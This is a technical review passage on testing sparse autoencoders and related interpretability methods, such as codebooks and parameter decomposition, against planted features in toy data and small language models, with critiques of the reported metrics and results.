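The team generated its vectors in the usual way, with 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and strengths between 0 and 1. It drew the features' firing probabilities from a correlated normal distribution, made them shrink exponentially down the list of features, and scaled them so that five features fired on average.

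The procedure for generating the data was meant to make some features more common than others and to make features fire together. A commenter pointed out that it correlates only the features' probabilities of firing, and that once these are set, each feature fires independently of the others. Sharkey agreed. The data may therefore have been an easier test than the description suggests.

The SAE had the usual two-part loss, with the penalty divided by the number of latents J:

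L = ‖x − x̂‖²/256 + (α/J)‖z‖₁

Conjecture trained SAEs over a grid of penalties α and dictionary sizes and scored each by MMCS, which would be about 0.2 for 512 random directions. With 512 latents, recovery was good for α between about 0.03 and 0.3. Below this range, an SAE could have a low reconstruction error and still recover the features poorly. With α at 0.1, dictionaries from one to eight times the true size recovered almost all the features.

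This improved on the K-SVD test because the SAE didn't need the exact number of features. But MMCS does little to penalize oversized dictionaries, and the report acknowledges that the metric doesn't account for redundant copies of a feature.

MMCS also doesn't measure how strongly a latent fires. An SAE can find every direction correctly and still underestimate every strength because of the L1 penalty. A commenter gave the example of an SAE with one latent that has to reconstruct the number 2. If its loss is (2 − x)² + x, where the second term is the L1 penalty, the loss is lowest at x = 1.5.

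In the original grid, larger dictionaries seemed to need larger penalties. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, correctly suspected that this came from dividing by the dictionary size somewhere in the loss, which meant that doubling the dictionary size halved the penalty on each latent's activation. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023) removed the division, and the same penalty then worked across a broad range of sizes. Without known features to check against, researchers could easily have mistaken the original pattern for a property of the data.

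### Signs of recovery without an answer key

To choose the penalty and dictionary size for a real model, the team needed measures that didn't require knowing the true features. They looked for measures that indicated the right settings on planted data, and proposed three.

The first was the number of dead latents, meaning latents that never fire. They almost never appeared when the dictionary was no larger than the planted one, but they did appear when the dictionary or the penalty was too large. The largest dictionary without dead latents had 512 latents, and the highest penalty at which it had no dead ones was 0.177, well inside the good range.

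They called the second "loss stickiness". As α rises, the reconstruction error and the L1 term each stay roughly constant over some range, and recovery was good where the two ranges overlapped. The method worked better for choosing the penalty than for choosing the dictionary size.

The third was agreement between dictionaries. Two SAEs that both find the true features must resemble each other, while two that fail will probably fail in different ways. The team compared each dictionary with all the larger ones, again using MMCS. A dictionary that is too small has to merge features or leave some out, so it matches the larger ones poorly. One that is too large contains dead latents with no counterpart elsewhere. Agreement should therefore peak at the true size, and it did so on the planted data.

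Agreement between SAEs is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. If the loss favours a particular wrong dictionary, as it does when one merged atom gives a lower loss than two separate ones, every well-trained SAE may learn that dictionary. This is unlikely when features mostly fire independently, but later work on planted data, such as *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, found SAEs learning combinations of features.

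### The mismatch with a language model

Conjecture then trained SAEs on activations from the MLP layers of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. MLP layers are the parts of a transformer made of ordinary neurons, and each one in this model had 1,024. If the planted data imitated real activations well, the three signs should have behaved in much the same way on both.

In the layer the report concentrates on, no latents died even in dictionaries of about 100,000, and the losses did not clearly indicate the right dictionary size. Agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. Random directions would give 0.15 or less, but 0.4 is still low enough to mean that SAEs of different sizes mostly learned different features.

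Taken at face value, the lack of dead latents would mean the layer held more than 100,000 features. The team warned readers not to trust this figure, and Sharkey later regretted publishing it because people read too much into it.

The report lists several possible explanations. Some concern the SAEs, which might have been too small or not fully trained. Others concern the planted data, which had only twice as many features as dimensions, no background noise, and directions with as many negative entries as positive ones, although MLP activations are usually positive. Real features might also lack a single consistent direction, in which case there would be no true dictionary to find.

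In the comments, Tom Lieberum, writing for his team, asked what justified the assumptions about the data and suggested checking how real MLP activations are distributed. He agreed with Steiner that two features per dimension was too easy. Sharkey accepted that real networks probably have much stronger interference and that this could explain a lot of the mismatch. He had avoided assumptions specific to MLP layers because the method should work on other activations too. Lieberum replied that the results suggested some assumption was wrong for MLPs, and that synthetic data closer to real activations would let researchers improve the method with confidence.

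Ryan Greenblatt asked why all the features had the same range of strengths, and Sharkey said there was no principled reason. Greenblatt also asked why the team had chosen the directions by hand instead of training a network like that of Elhage and colleagues and using the directions it learned. Sharkey answered that such networks spread their features about as far apart as possible, and that random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly as far apart without the extra training.

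This answer is reasonable for features that are equally common and independent. It is weaker for correlated features, because the network of Elhage and colleagues places those according to which ones fire together, and random directions don't reflect this. Greenblatt also suggested training a network to compute something with known features in superposition, then trying to recover those features. Sharkey liked this as a middle ground between synthetic vectors and language models.

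### The update and the replication

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried again in early 2023 and published the results as slides, *Minor sparse coding update*. They made the planted data harder, with eight features per dimension, and replaced the exponential decay in frequency with a power law. They also switched to a narrower language model, with a width of 16 instead of 256 and still six layers. The plots for the planted data and the language model now looked much more alike.

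Sharkey strongly suspected that the SAEs in the first attempt were undertrained. That may be true, but the team had changed both the planted data and the language model, so the closer match doesn't show which change mattered. It is equally consistent with Lieberum's criticism of the data.

Similar plots also don't guarantee that the latents are clean. The slides give labels for a random sample of 31 latents, including commas after numbers and the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". Six are labelled as polysemantic (responsive to several unrelated things) or possibly polysemantic. One fired for both "Eqs" and parts of words about the brain.

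Logan Riggs and a colleague had meanwhile reproduced the experiments on planted data with new code, which they made public because Conjecture's was proprietary. The small-transformer replication then applied the method to a language model of width 32, with 128 neurons in each MLP layer. The individual similarities averaged in the MMCS, which Lieberum had suggested examining, fell into two distinct groups. Some latents had a nearly identical match in a larger dictionary, while the others had a best match with a similarity of around 0.25 to 0.4, which is what random directions would give in 128 dimensions.

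The average had hidden this split. In a dictionary of 512 latents, most had a close partner. In a dictionary of 2,048, most did not, and many of those without one never fired, but more latents had close partners than in the smaller dictionary. MMCS can therefore fall while the number of repeatable latents grows. The same might have been true of the disappointing 0.4 in the interim report, but we can't tell from an average.

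The replication found only mixed support for undertraining as the cause. Agreement rose with more training, but so slowly that it might never have become complete. The replication also tested whether each learned direction involved only a few neurons, as toy models of superposition had led some researchers to expect. By one measure, the repeatable latents effectively used about 85 of 128 neurons, slightly more than the 82 for a random direction.

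### Language models without an answer key

In a later comment on the interim report, Sharkey names two 2023 projects that extended the work on SAEs in language models. One was by Cunningham and others, whom he supervised, and the other was by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. Neither project could measure recovery of the true features, so both relied mainly on whether the latents made sense to a reader.

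Cunningham and colleagues used an automated version of this test. A language model writes a description of the text that makes a latent fire, and the score depends on how well that description predicts the latent's activity on other text. On average, SAE latents scored higher than single neurons and than directions from other ways of decomposing the activations. They also reported that SAEs let them pinpoint the features behind a task more precisely, and that changing individual features had predictable effects on the model's output.

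Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to about 131,000 latents on activations from 8 billion data points, and described the resulting features as relatively interpretable. They used far more data than the interim report had, and a much simpler model.

The comparisons with neurons are good evidence that SAEs make activations easier to read, but weaker evidence that SAEs find the true features, since a latent that merges two related features could still be easy to describe. An SAE could also get a high average score despite missing features, whereas a test with planted features can measure directly how many are missing.

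Sharkey also thought, according to his comment, that SAEs probably find directions that are easy to separate in the activations, which may not be the ones the network uses in its computation. Conjecture's planted data could not have exposed this problem, because a program generated its vectors and no network computed with them. A test would need a network that computes with known features, as Greenblatt had suggested.

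## Correlated and hierarchical planted features, 2024 to 2025

In most earlier planted data for SAEs, features fired independently of one another, but real concepts often occur together. For example, the concept "starts with S" is always present when the word "short" is. Träuble and colleagues had already shown that correlated factors mislead VAEs trained on images. From 2024, researchers working on language models planted features that tend to occur together and found that SAEs could rebuild the data well while learning the wrong directions.

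### Composed features and the missing basis

The 2024 toy experiment in which SAEs learned combinations of features was motivated by a concern that the L1 penalty rewards merging features that often occur together. For example, an SAE might use one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

The experimenters planted two pairs of features, x₁ and x₂, and y₁ and y₂. Each input contained one feature from each pair, and the four combinations were equally common. A small network like that of Elhage and colleagues represented the features in two dimensions, with x₁ opposite x₂ on one axis and y₁ opposite y₂ on the other. They then trained SAEs on these activations, using one dataset in which the two features in an input always had the same strength and another in which their strengths were independent. In both cases, the SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions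 halfway between the planted ones, each representing a combination such as x₂ with y₁. Penalizing similar latents did not help the SAEs recover the planted directions.

Readers objected that the SAE's training data don't show which basis the experimenters chose. When the strengths are equal, every activation lies on one of four diagonal rays. Planting four features along those rays and letting one fire at a time would produce the same data. The diagonals are then at least as good an answer as the planted directions. One of the experimenters accepted this criticism.

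The objection is overstated for the second dataset, where the activations fill a square whose sides run parallel to the planted directions. A method that looks for independent components could use the square's orientation to find those directions. The L1 penalty, however, slightly favours the diagonals, which are the wrong directions, even though both dictionaries use two latents on almost every input. For an input with strengths a and b, the total activation is a + b with the planted directions, which averages 1, and √2 times the larger strength with the diagonals, which averages 0.94.

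The experimenters also let features appear alone in three quarters of the inputs. The planted directions then have the lower average penalty (0.63 compared with 0.77), but the SAEs still didn't find them reliably. This looks more like a failure of the optimiser. A commenter had noticed that few SAEs came close to the lowest possible loss even in the first experiment, and suspected that such tiny models get stuck easily.

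### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied hierarchies, in which a child feature fires only when its parent does. In their main example, "starts with S" is the parent and "short" is the child.

Let p and c be the directions of the parent and the child, perpendicular and of length one, and let each feature always fire with strength 1. An SAE with two latents can rebuild every input perfectly in two ways:

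| Input | Active latents if the directions are p and c | Active latents if the directions are p and p + c |
|---|---|---|
| Another word starting with S (p) | 1 | 1 |
| "short" (p + c) | 2 | 1 |

With the directions p and p + c, the latent for "short" has absorbed the parent's direction, and the parent's latent must not activate on "short". This is possible if the encoder projects the input onto p − c, which gives 1 for p and 0 for p + c.

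In the toy model, the parent fires on 25 percent of inputs and the child on 5 percent. Absorption therefore lowers the average number of active latents for this pair from 0.30 to 0.25. Chanin and colleagues prove that the L1 penalty also falls steadily as the child's latent takes over more of the parent's direction, while the reconstruction stays perfect. Their proof allows the absorbing latent's direction to be longer than one. If its length is fixed at one, its activation has to rise to √2, and absorption lowers the pair's average total activation only from 0.30 to 0.27.

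They trained SAEs with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature was made the child of another, absorption appeared in that pair, and the other two features were unaffected. The parent's latent still pointed in exactly the right direction, so it would get a perfect score on a metric based on directions. But it did not fire on any input containing the child, so its recall was 80 percent.

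The objection about the missing basis applies here too. The pair contributes only two vectors to the data, p and p + c, and nothing marks c as a feature in its own right. Two variations on the experiment partly answer this:

- When the parent's strength varied, absorption became partial. The parent's latent fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and not at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75.
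- When 5 percent of the child's firings occurred without the parent, the parent's latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1 when the parent was alone.

In the second variation, the SAE partly absorbed the parent even though the data contained c by itself and so provided evidence of the planted feature.

Chanin and colleagues write that the toy model reproduced a pattern they had seen in a language model, Gemma-2-2B, so they seem to have used the toy model to isolate the cause. First letters gave them partial ground truth in Gemma-2-2B, since anyone can check how a word starts. In one SAE, a latent seemed to mean "starts with S" and detected such words with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but a latent specific to that word did.

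To test whether the "short" latent had taken over the parent's role, they trained a probe (a simple linear classifier) to find the model's "starts with S" direction. The latent had a small component along this direction, but it fired strongly enough to make up for the component's size. Switching the latent off changed the model's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other latent. The effect disappeared when they removed the component along the probe's direction before switching the latent off.

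This is strong confirmation because it shows that the absorbed component affects the model's answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more in wider and sparser SAEs. But the evidence comes from one family of features, and their measure works only up to layer 17 of Gemma, after which the model has moved the spelling information elsewhere.

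### Feature hedging

Absorption happens when the SAE has a latent for both parent and child. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, asked what happens when it has too few latents. They trained an SAE with one latent on two perpendicular features. Feature f₁ fired on a quarter of inputs, and they varied how f₂ depended on it:

| Relation | Chance of f₂ when f₁ is on | Chance of f₂ when f₁ is off | Direction learned | Does a larger L1 penalty help? |
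|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | f₁ | not needed |
| f₂ is a child of f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ plus some f₂ | no |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | f₁ plus some f₂ | yes |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | f₁ minus some f₂ | no |

A simple calculation explains the signs. If the latent fires exactly when f₁ does, the best direction for reconstruction is f₁ plus a multiple of f₂. That multiple is the chance of f₂ when f₁ is present minus its chance when f₁ is absent. For the child this gives f₁ + 0.2f₂, and the trained latent had a slightly larger f₂ component, about 0.25. When the features are independent, the difference is zero, and the SAE's offset accounts for the average amount of f₂.

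The squared error drives this. In one of the cases for which Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss, f₁ fires alone on 30 percent of inputs and together with its child f₂ on 10 percent. Suppose the encoder and decoder use the same direction, f₁ tilted by an angle θ towards f₂, with no offset. The average squared error is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The true direction, θ = 0, gives 0.10, while the minimum is 0.07, at about 17 degrees. One latent is active on all of these inputs whether or not it is tilted, so counting active latents does not favor the true direction. With positive correlation, a larger L1 penalty helps because a tilted latent also fires when f₂ appears alone.

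Chanin and colleagues first found hedging in a toy model, then looked for it in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent. They added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones. They then subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. As a control, they trained an unexpanded copy for just as long.

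The effect was much larger in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present with 65,536. In one case, a single new latent fired on links to CSS files (style sheets for web pages). The old latent that lost most of the new direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. Hedging predicts this, but the evidence is less direct than the evidence for absorption because nobody had an independent record of the missing features.

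The width of an SAE is hard to choose because absorption gets worse as the SAE gets wider and hedging gets worse as it gets narrower.

### How the wrong L0 can give wrong features

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an SAE with an incorrect L0 learns incorrect features. The hedging calculation shows how this can happen even when the SAE has enough latents.

Suppose a TopK SAE has one latent for each of two perpendicular features, and k = 1. Each feature fires alone on 15 percent of inputs, and both fire on 10 percent. With the true directions, the SAE must omit one feature whenever both fire, so the average squared error is 0.10. If each latent tilts towards the other feature, the error follows the same formula as before, and a tilt of 17 degrees again reduces it to 0.07. Someone comparing dictionaries by their error at this L0 would choose the wrong one. With k = 2, the true dictionary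 has no error.

An L0 that is too high causes a different problem. Suppose every input contains just one of the two features, but k is 2. Latents along f₂ and f₁ − ½f₂ can then reconstruct every input perfectly, because f₁ is the sum of f₁ − ½f₂ and ½f₂. Many other pairs can too, so minimising the squared error doesn't necessarily recover the true pair.

Nobody knows the right k for a language model, but in the first-letter results from Gemma, SAEs with a low L0 tended to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to have latents with low precision and high recall. The cleanest latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the results also differ between letters.

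### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are the best-known attempt to prevent absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines them as several SAEs of increasing size, trained together, in which each smaller one consists of the first latents of the next. The loss is

L = Σ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ), summed over the sizes m

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone and Sₘ is the sparsity penalty on them. (TopK versions leave out Sₘ.) The sizes can be fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch of data.

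Suppose the smallest level contains only the latent for "starts with S". This level's squared error on "short" is 2 if that latent doesn't fire and 1 if it does. Absorption therefore carries a penalty that an ordinary SAE's loss doesn't include.

However, the smallest levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, which are the most prone to hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues planted one parent with three children and trained a Matryoshka SAE with a one-latent inner level. They multiplied that level's loss by a coefficient β. With β = 0 the SAE showed absorption, and with a version equivalent to an infinite β it showed hedging. Absorption subtracts the children from the parent's encoder and hedging adds them, so at β = 0.25 the two errors roughly cancelled and the SAE was nearly perfect.

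Chanin and colleagues then tried the idea on Gemma-2-2B, using five levels of 128 to 32,768 latents. They gave each level's loss a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger level's loss. A fraction of about 0.75 did better than 0 (an ordinary SAE) or 1 (a standard Matryoshka SAE) on feature splitting, sparse probing and a test of removing chosen concepts. Higher fractions did better on a related test of removing spurious concepts, and they could not fully explain the difference.

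The toy results correctly suggested that an intermediate weight would be best on most measures, but they couldn't be used to determine its value. Chanin and colleagues also show that one coefficient per level cannot always balance the two errors for every feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested loss also doesn't guarantee the same features in different training runs.

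### Penalising disagreement between SAEs

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, turned agreement between SAEs, which Conjecture had used as a sign of recovery, into a training objective. They train several SAEs in parallel and add this penalty to the loss:

α × average of (1 − MMCS) over all pairs of SAEs

They also restart an SAE with new random weights if too many of its latents are inactive early in training.

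Marks and colleagues planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, split into 12 groups so that related features would fire together. Their description of the data is inconsistent. According to the formula, each sample uses three features from one group, but they report 36 active features per sample and set k to 36. Three features from every group would make 36, but features in different groups would then fire independently, and those in the same group would tend to exclude one another. If only three were active, k was twelve times too high. It is therefore unclear how well this experiment tests correlated features.

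For two ordinary SAEs, a latent's similarity to its partner in the other SAE correlated at 0.625 with its similarity to a planted feature. But each SAE also had a cluster of latents, about 5 or 15 depending on the starting weights, that closely matched latents in the other SAE without closely matching any planted feature. With restarts and the penalty together, this cluster disappeared and the SAEs recovered more of the planted features. Restarts may account for much of the improvement in reconstruction, since adding the penalty changed the final error by only 2.4 percent.

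On the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, Marks and colleagues compared reconstruction errors:

| k | Ordinary SAE | Feature-aligned SAE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00160 | 0.00132 | −17.5% |
| 12 | 0.00135 | 0.00121 | −10.4% |
| 18 | 0.00122 | 0.00116 | −4.9% |
| 24 | 0.00112 | 0.00114 | +1.8% |
| 30 | 0.00105 | 0.00114 | +8.6% |

(Their headline figure for k = 6 is 21 percent because they divide by the new error instead of the old one.) They also put the SAEs' reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted text. The feature-aligned SAEs did better at every k, but their loss was still 9.4 to 10.1, compared with 3.1 for the unmodified model. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so all of these SAEs lost most of the information GPT-2 uses to predict text.

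The penalty has the same blind spot as Conjecture's test, since two SAEs that both absorb the parent's direction can agree perfectly.

### Reweighting the reconstruction error

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses theoretically when an SAE can recover planted features in superposition. The SAE has no offset or L1 penalty, and its encoder and decoder share weights. The analysis assumes the features fire independently and no two planted directions have a positive cosine similarity. In the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every active input contains a single feature, the planted directions minimise the loss and the SAE recovers the strength of every feature. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as features, this solution is unique.

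Interference prevents accurate recovery when several features fire together. In one of their examples, three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If the features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, projecting the activation onto each direction and applying the ReLU gives 0.3, 0 and 0, so the second and third features are lost.

However, only part of this failure is due to the SAE. The three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would therefore produce the same activation, and no method could determine which set the experimenter had planted. The SAE's own failure is that its strengths of 0.3, 0 and 0 don't reconstruct the activation.

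To reduce the problem, Cui and colleagues multiply the error in each dimension of the activations by a weight before squaring it. Dimensions in which many features interfere should get smaller weights. Since the interference is unknown in practice, they use variance as a stand-in and give larger weights to dimensions with higher variance.

They tested this on 200 planted features that a toy network had compressed into 20 dimensions. As the features became sparser, ordinary SAE latents responded to fewer of them, which the theory predicts. When the features were less sparse, the reweighted SAE recovered their strengths more accurately than an ordinary SAE did, with a similar error in reconstructing the activations.

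On the language model Pythia-160M, reweighting raised the average interpretability score over 12 layers from 76.1 to 79.8 percent. Every layer improved by 0.8 to 6.9 points. The score comes from a version of the automated description test that Cunningham and colleagues used. The synthetic test measured how accurately the SAE recovered planted strengths, so the two improvements are encouraging but don't confirm the same claim.

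Greater sparsity wouldn't solve the problem of hierarchies either. The theorem assumes independent features, but the word "short" never appears without "starts with S", no matter how rare "short" is.

### Why a one-step encoder falls short

An SAE can also infer the wrong strengths even when its dictionary is right. This can happen with the three directions 120 degrees apart, even if at most two features fire at once. That limit makes the non-negative strengths unique, so they can in principle be recovered.

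Suppose the encoder projects the input onto each direction. If feature 1 fires alone with strength 1, its latent correctly gives 1. If features 1 and 2 both fire with strength 1, each reduces the other's projection by 0.5, so their latents give 0.5 instead of 1. Doubling the encoder's weights corrects the second case, but feature 1 alone then gives 2. A method that solves a separate optimisation problem for each input can get both cases right.

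O'Neill and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They call the difference between the encoder's answer and the best sparse answer the amortisation gap. Their argument has four steps:

1. Before the ReLU, the encoder's outputs are weighted sums of its inputs, so the outputs for two features firing together are the sums of their separate outputs.
2. When feature 1 fires alone, its own latent must give the right strength and every other latent must be at or below zero. The same holds for feature 2.
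3. When both fire, each latent must still give the right strength. The contribution of one feature to the other's latent must therefore be exactly zero.
4. Applied to every pair, this requires a separate, independent output for each of N features. But the activations have only M dimensions, and a linear map can't produce N independent outputs from M dimensions if M is smaller than N.

The theorem is about recovering every possible sparse input exactly, so, as O'Neill and colleagues note, it doesn't contradict earlier results in which simple autoencoders succeed with high probability on randomly generated data. It also doesn't cover encoders that work in several steps. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses such an encoder, building matching pursuit into an SAE, and tests it with an extended version of the Matryoshka paper's synthetic code.

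To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues gave each method the true dictionary for 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. An encoder with an extra hidden layer, known as an MLP encoder, had an MCC for the strengths nearly 10 percent higher than the SAE's. Optimising the SAE's estimated strengths separately for each input did best, although the MCC was still only about 0.75. Some of the planted strengths were negative, which may explain part of this method's advantage, because a ReLU can't output negative values. This can't explain the MLP encoder's advantage, since that encoder ends in the same kind of function.

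When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding inferred the strengths best, with an MCC more than 10 percent above the others. The ranking was different on GPT-2 small, where O'Neill and colleagues scored 500 latents from each method with a similar description test. The median F1 was 0.83 for the MLP encoder and around 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding. O'Neill and colleagues think their sparse coding was poorly trained at this scale, but they do not explain why the MLP encoder scored so much higher than the SAE.

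## Known states and mechanisms inside trained networks, 2023 to 2026

A method can recover every planted direction from a network's activations without showing how the network computes with them. Starting in 2023, researchers tested other methods much as Greenblatt had suggested testing SAEs. They trained small networks on tasks with known hidden states or steps, then looked for those states or steps inside the networks.

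### Codes for the states of a machine

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) inserts codebooks, which are lists of learned vectors called codes, into a transformer's layers. A codebook replaces each activation vector with the sum of the k codes that have the highest cosine similarity to it. A code is therefore either on or off, unlike an SAE latent, which can fire at any strength.

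Training starts from an ordinary trained network and continues with the loss

L = L_task + λ · (squared distance between each activation and the codes that replace it)

The distance term adjusts only the codes. Without it, the codes tend to grow, because cosine similarity ignores length. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the network and trained only the codes, the results were much worse, so they train both, and the network they interpret differs slightly from the original.

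The planted test used a finite-state machine with 100 numbered states. Each state leads with equal probability to one of ten others, which were chosen at random in advance. The network receives a sequence of states as single digits, so that 18, 00, 39 becomes 1 8 0 0 3 9, and has to predict the next digit. To predict well, it must identify the current state from two digits, because each state has its own set of successors.

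Tamkin and colleagues analysed a four-layer transformer with k = 1, so each codebook passed on a single code. In the last three MLP layers, they found some codes that fire on the second digit of a particular state and others that fire on a particular digit after a particular state. The machine has 100 states, fewer than the 128 neurons in each MLP layer. Only its 686 state-and-digit combinations outnumber the network's neurons, though Tamkin and colleagues describe the machine as having far more hidden states than the network has neurons.

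The state codes detected their states with an average precision of 97.1 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the best single neuron at the same recall. Tamkin and colleagues chose these codes because each fired reliably on one state, so selection accounts for some of the precision, though they also searched for the best neuron.

To test whether the network uses the codes, they then replaced the active code in the MLP layers with the code for a different state and compared the network's predictions with those it normally makes in that state. Across 500 random transitions, the predictions moved most of the way to the other state's, and for the state-and-digit codes they became almost identical. Changing a single MLP layer, or all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. These results are stronger evidence that the network uses the codes than the precision figures are, because a code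 could track a state perfectly without affecting the output.

However, the codebooks made the network much worse at the task:

| Codebooks | Codes active (k) | Valid transitions in generated sequences |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention and MLP layers (the network analysed) | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention and MLP layers | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention and MLP layers | 128 | 95.8% |

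The clean match between codes and states therefore comes from a network that gets more than a third of its transitions wrong. With 128 codes active, the network does nearly as well as the original, but a single code no longer identifies its state.

Tamkin and colleagues then studied two language models, a one-layer model trained on children's stories and a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Because English text has no list of true states, they selected codes that seemed to have a simple meaning, such as years beginning with 2, and wrote a text-matching rule for each. The codes matched the rules with over 30 percent higher average precision than the best neurons. Forcing the football codes to be active raised the share of generated passages that mentioned football from 7.5 to 95 percent, and forcing the dragon codes to be active raised the share that mentioned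 dragons from 2.5 to 65 percent.

The larger model's next-token accuracy fell from 50.5 to 46.7 percent, about the accuracy of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The rules also cover only codes that someone had already found easy to interpret, whereas the planted machine came with a complete list of states to look for.

### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which divides up a network's weights without changing the network. It writes the full list of weights, θ, as a sum of components P₁ + P₂ + …, each as long as θ. Each component should be one mechanism. For example, if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, some part of its weights must hold that fact, and deleting this part should make no difference on inputs where the fact isn't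 needed.

APD trains the components with three losses:

- **Faithfulness** is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components. Without it, the components could form a different network that happens to give the same outputs.
- **Minimality** allows only a few components per input. The method estimates from gradients how much each component affects the output, keeps the most influential ones, and penalises any difference between their output and the original network's.
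- **Simplicity** is Σ |s|ᵖ, with p below 1, summed over the singular values s of the active components' weight matrices. This pushes most singular values to zero, which leaves matrices that read from and write to only a few directions. Without it, the whole network could count as one component.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three kinds of small trained network. The simplest was the toy model of superposition, which uses a matrix W to represent n features in fewer than n dimensions. If only feature c is on, the network multiplies every column of W except column c by zero when it compresses the input. The natural mechanism for feature c is therefore a matrix with column c of W and zeros elsewhere. These matrices add up to W, and the network uses only one of them when one feature is on. Braun and colleagues call them "reasonable candidates" for the ground truth, which is fair because the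 matrices were inferred from the trained weights, not planted.

They scored the match by MMCS and by the ratio of the learned column's length to the true one:

| Toy model | MMCS | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

The larger model is the better test because forty random directions in ten dimensions would get an MMCS of about 0.6, while five random directions in a plane would get about 0.8. In both models, the directions are almost exactly right, but the components are 7 to 11 percent too short. An L1 penalty similarly makes an SAE underestimate strengths, and Braun and colleagues suspect a similar conflict between the minimality and simplicity losses. A standard matrix decomposition such as the SVD could not have found the five mechanisms, because it splits a matrix of rank two into at most two parts.

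The second network has 100 inputs and a single layer of 50 neurons, and must output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each input. A residual connection carries xᵢ around the layer to the output, so the neurons have to compute only the 100 ReLU functions, which is twice as many functions as there are neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation and expected each function to have its own mechanism, spread over several neurons.

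APD found a component for each of the 100 inputs, and each component used largely the same neurons as the original network did for that input. To check that the components were separate, Braun and colleagues deleted half of them at a time. The output barely changed when they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they deleted those components. Some components also did part of the computation for a second input.

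The third network splits the 50 neurons across two layers, so each mechanism should span both. APD again found components that did, but more of them handled two inputs.

### Random masks instead of a fixed number of components

APD takes a lot of memory because every component is as large as the whole network. The experimenter also has to set the number of active components, and APD recovered the expected mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings. This is a serious problem because APD is meant for networks where nobody knows the right number.

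*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, a method that splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads from one direction and writes to one direction, and a matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. A mechanism that needs several directions or layers is then a group of subcomponents, which is easy to identify by eye in the toy models.

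In place of a fixed number of active components, small networks learn to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g, between 0 and 1, on each input. Training then works as follows:

1. Multiply each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1.
2. Run the network with these altered weights and penalise any difference from the original output.
3. Penalise the values of g for being above zero.

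A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can take any value from fully off to fully on, and the network's output has to stay about the same whichever value it takes. The penalty on g lowers the importance of subcomponents the output doesn't depend on.

The randomness matters when subcomponents cancel. Suppose A adds 1 to an output and B subtracts 1. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that only deletes all the unimportant parts together could label both as unimportant. If SPD sets g = 0 for both, it multiplies them by independent random numbers, and the average squared error is 1/6. Training can remove this error only by raising both importances to 1, which correctly marks both as used by the network.

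On the toy models of superposition, SPD reached an MMCS of 1.000 for both sizes, with length ratios of 0.993 and 1.010, so almost no shrinkage remained. The run with five features had 20 subcomponents available, and the 15 surplus ones ended up with negligible weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues also made the test harder by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of the network. In two dimensions this matrix has rank two, so SPD should find two subcomponents for it and five for W. SPD found exactly those seven, while APD failed on this model. SPD also succeeded on a three-layer version of the compressed-computation network, whereas APD had struggled with more than two layers.

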